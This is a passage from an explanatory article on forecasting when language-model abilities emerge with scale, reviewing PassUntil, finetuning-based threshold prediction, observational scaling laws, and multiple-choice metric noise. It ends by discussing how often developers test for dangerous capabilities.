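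The hard part is getting those measurements and knowing whether the task follows the formula. A forecast is more useful if it is based on models that still perform at chance, and if it predicts the performance of a model that uses far more computation than they did. So far, researchers have made forecasts that meet one condition or the other, but not both.

### Counting very rare successes

Ordinary tests miss very rare successes, which leaves no curve to extend. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, get round this with PassUntil. For each question, the model generates random answers until r of them are right, and the number of attempts, K, gives the estimate:

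success rate ≈ r / K

They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model kept failing.

They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of the largest model, applying the formula above with model size in place of computation. One forecast used the average over the whole test. The other used a separate curve for each question, because models improve on easy questions earlier than on hard ones. They used the loss on the right answer for questions that were too hard for the small models to give a usable success rate.

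| Test | Real success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question | Relative error by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs), series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 3% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% error, the smallest of the four. A match that close is partly luck, since one or two successes per question are too few to measure the real rate so precisely. The estimate r/K is also too high on average. If a model is right in 1% of attempts and sampling stops at the second success, the average estimate is about 2%. The forecasts and the results share this bias, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates are probably too high.

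The forecasts didn't reach far ahead. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and, because the training data grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times as much computation to train. All the actual scores were below 6%, so the experiment didn't cover the steep part of any task's curve. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds often enough to hide a small improvement.

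Some tasks didn't follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate sped up in a way the formula doesn't allow. The smallest models never succeeded on the other three, so there were too few data points to tell. The speedup can't be explained by a task having several steps. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task, and improvement slows down relative to the formula.

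Their alternative is that a model contains more than one mechanism for the task, and the better one determines the result. For example, let N be model size in arbitrary units, and let two mechanisms have these values of −log Q:

old: 10 / N^0.1

new: 100 / N^0.6

The old mechanism is better up to N = 100, where both succeed 0.2% of the time. Someone who fitted a curve to models up to that size would find a perfect fit and forecast 1.9% at N = 10,000. The real success rate there would be 67%, because the new mechanism would have taken over. Measuring the small models more precisely wouldn't help unless it could separate the two mechanisms. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the five tasks better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues also fitted these curves after the results were known instead of forecasting them.

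### Finetuning small models to find a threshold early

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that models still at chance on a task can beat chance after finetuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Using more examples allowed even weaker models to beat chance.

They describe each curve by its bend. With E for the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise,

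score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score at chance and A is the slope after the bend. The bend moves with the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k (log D)^a + C

Here k, a and C are constants. Snell and colleagues fitted both formulas together to the finetuned models, then extrapolated the second to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model will beat chance without finetuning.

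They tested this on saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the forecast using only copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, and used the larger models to find the real thresholds. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest copies from the fit to see how early the method would have worked.

| Test | Computation at the threshold, compared with the strongest model needed for the forecast |
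|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. In a further experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the forecast threshold lay 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. Snell and colleagues convert that threshold into a model of about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would put the size wrong by a factor of nearly three. Many of the forecasts had errors smaller than 0.1, but the method was less consistent than the table suggests. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another, made from weaker models, succeeded.

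The LLaMA 2 forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that even the largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of the time. The forecast range was 250 to 500 billion parameters, which nobody can check without training a larger model on the same data.

The reason finetuning moves the threshold is unknown. Finetuning might bring out an ability the model already has, or it might speed up a change that more pre-training would have caused. The method also needs training examples, often at least a few hundred, so to forecast a dangerous skill a developer would have to collect examples of it and train a model in it. Snell and colleagues suspect that finetuning will be less informative about work that combines many skills, such as acting as an agent. Safety testers worry most about this kind of ability.

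### Predicting one score from other scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed the scores of 77 published models from 21 families on standard tests instead of training new models. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, which accounts for nearly 80%, roughly measures general ability. The second puts more weight on mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

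They then predict success on a new task from a weighted sum of the three numbers:

log[Q / (1 − Q)] = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + constant

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If it rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. Steady progress in the underlying abilities therefore makes the success rate rise steeply but smoothly.

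Ruan and colleagues fitted this to the 47 weaker models and tested it on the 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, among them three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on training computation, which isn't comparable between model families. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before the next models came out. That September they checked the formulas on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts were still accurate. This is the best evidence that some of the famous jumps were predictable, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models.

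This forecast is weaker than it looks, though, because the formula requires the stronger model's scores on the standard tests, so somebody has to train that model first. Within a family, the three numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, so a developer could estimate them in advance, but the error in that estimate would add to the error in the formula. The fit also requires some models that have begun to succeed at the task. On arithmetic, Ruan and colleagues had to remove many of the better models from the weaker group because they were already nearly perfect, and including them would have made the forecast trivial.

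The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is encouraging for safety testing because agent tests are slow and expensive, but on one of the two collections of agent tasks, GPT-4 was the only model held out to test the predictions. Berti and colleagues describe a related 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, which looks for simpler tasks that small models can already do and whose scores correlate with the later ability.

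### Wrong answers spoil the forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue that this is because scores depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. For example, a model might give the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option.

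The next table shows the probabilities that three invented models give to the four options for one question. These don't add up to 1, because a language model also gives some probability to other text. The score divides by the total for the four options.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
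| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Right option's share of the total | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Multiple-choice grade | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The probability of the right option triples at each step, but the grade still goes from right to wrong and back. Even though the Brier score is continuous, it gets much worse before it improves.

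To measure how common this is, Schaeffer and colleagues took five families of models and 12 tests and checked, question by question, how closely each score followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90% of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the options reduced this share to 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed the share little, and switching to accuracy lowered it further. The other tests showed similar patterns.

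These errors don't cancel out over a large test. If a wrong option gains probability, it hardly matters when that option was far behind, but the model loses a whole mark when the option overtakes the right one. Forecasting accuracy would therefore require a curve for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, perhaps because larger models recognise better what a plausible answer looks like. But at any given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether such curves would work.

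This also qualifies the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in which the Brier score made the jumps in LaMDA's scores disappear. A score can change smoothly enough to show no jump and still be too irregular to forecast. It is therefore better to forecast the probability of the right answer itself, though that doesn't predict when a model will start to choose that answer.

### How regular task scores are

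Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and plotted the scores against loss. Scores improved along a regular curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, they got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

Whether performance improved regularly also depended on the experimental set-up. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study with different models and experimental details, and three of those gave clearly different curves. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but improved regularly in the other, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models there had losses too similar to show one. Some of the 61% may therefore reflect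 poor measurement, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques could make forecasts more reliable.

Five months later, a team at Apple reported much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula at the start of this section to 12 well-known tests. For multiple-choice tests, they first corrected the scores for guessing, so that 40% on four-option questions counts as 20%. They then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

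Forecasting the score directly from the amount of computation worked better than forecasting the loss first and converting it into a score. The two-step method had about three times the relative error, because small errors in the forecast loss grew in the conversion.

The two results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used one design, one mixture of data, carefully chosen training settings and popular tests. More importantly, they fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They write that forecasts become reliable only beyond a certain amount of computation, which differs between tasks. Their formula therefore predicts how an ability will improve after it appears, but provides very little information about when it will appear. When they trained on a different dataset with little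 code or mathematics, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance, so the point at which an ability appears also depends on the data.

Poor training settings can also make small models look worse than necessary. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random combinations of settings on models of different sizes. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations would therefore include none of the good ones 72% of the time with the small model and 27% of the time with the larger one. The scaling law for loss did not show up with 4 or 16 combinations per size, and was accurate only with 256. These results concern loss in very small models, but the same effect could produce an apparent jump if a series of small models were tuned carelessly.

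The table puts the forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | State of the weaker models | Reach in computation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Very rare successes | About 2.6 times | 0.05% to 19% of the score |
| Snell and colleagues | At or near chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Under 0.1 in loss |
| Krajewski and colleagues | At least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average |

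OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming score from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute but, as Snell and colleagues point out, smaller models already had that ability. When the smaller models still perform at chance, the furthest anyone has shown a forecast to work is about four times their compute.

### Steady and sudden records at the frontier

Results from the newest models seem to support both sides of the debate over whether gains can be forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability, and the best score on it has risen steadily by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

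The two records are compatible, just as a smooth loss is compatible with jumps in individual skills. An index that has risen steadily suggests the next model will improve by a similar amount overall, but it can't be used to predict which tests that model will suddenly pass.

Neither record shows the effect of scale, because both track scores by date, and successive models differ in much more than size, as GPT-4o and o1 did. The models that held the ARC-AGI-3 record in March and September came from different companies. Developers also work on the weaknesses that a prominent new test reveals. Half a year of such work could produce a steep rise without any threshold in scale, though the rise could equally hide one.

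A model's score also depends on the software around it. The 62.7% comes from a standard set-up that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, without further training, the same model scored 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

### How often to test

Developers test for dangerous abilities so they can put safeguards in place in time. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, lists the unpredictable emergence of capabilities as one of the technical obstacles to managing risk.

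The first company frameworks set a maximum interval between tests, measured in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. OpenAI's draft of December 2023 called for new tests after every doubling. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for sixfold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also wanted tests every three months, to catch gains from finetuning. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, and Anthropic's version of February 2026 is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The old numbers are still useful for working out what assumptions a testing interval depends on.

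If the metric creates the jumps, the precision of the test matters more than the interval. The table applies the formula from the start of this section to a model that now succeeds 0.1% of the time. The exponent in the bottom row is roughly the one that fitted GPT-3's results on three-digit addition.

| α | After 2 times the computation | After 4 times | After 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
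| 0.5 | 0.8% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.85 | 2% | 12% | 22% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a test with 100 questions would probably show zero now and, in the worst case here, 22% at the next test, one sixfold step later. With 10,000 attempts, a tester would see about ten successes now and could start fitting a curve. Even this low rate may matter. If an attacker can check automatically whether an attempt worked, and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

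If there are real thresholds, measuring smaller models more precisely will not help, because they lack the ability. Testing at shorter intervals limits how far past a threshold a model can get before somebody notices, but it gives no warning beforehand. Finetuning might give one. If it predicted dangerous abilities as far ahead as Snell and colleagues found for their four tasks, a developer who tested at every doubling could be sure of a warning on three of the four. Testing at every fourfold increase would guarantee a warning on only one, and testing at every sixfold increase on none. A developer who takes real thresholds seriously would therefore want safeguards ready before training the larger model, not after testing it.

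If a flat score hides gradual progress, testing the model's answers more often only confirms that they are still wrong. The tester needs to look inside the network. The progress measures for parities and modular addition worked because researchers already knew the solution, but no such measure exists for a skill like breaking into computer systems. Finetuning may be the nearest substitute if it brings out abilities that are already partly formed, but Snell and colleagues couldn't determine whether it does.

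Scheduling tests by training computation also misses any gain that comes after training. The model that went from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would not have triggered a new test under any of the three computation rules, and a three-month rule would have caught the change only if the testers had used the better software. Testers therefore have to repeat the tests when the tools around a model change, and use the best tools a determined user could build.
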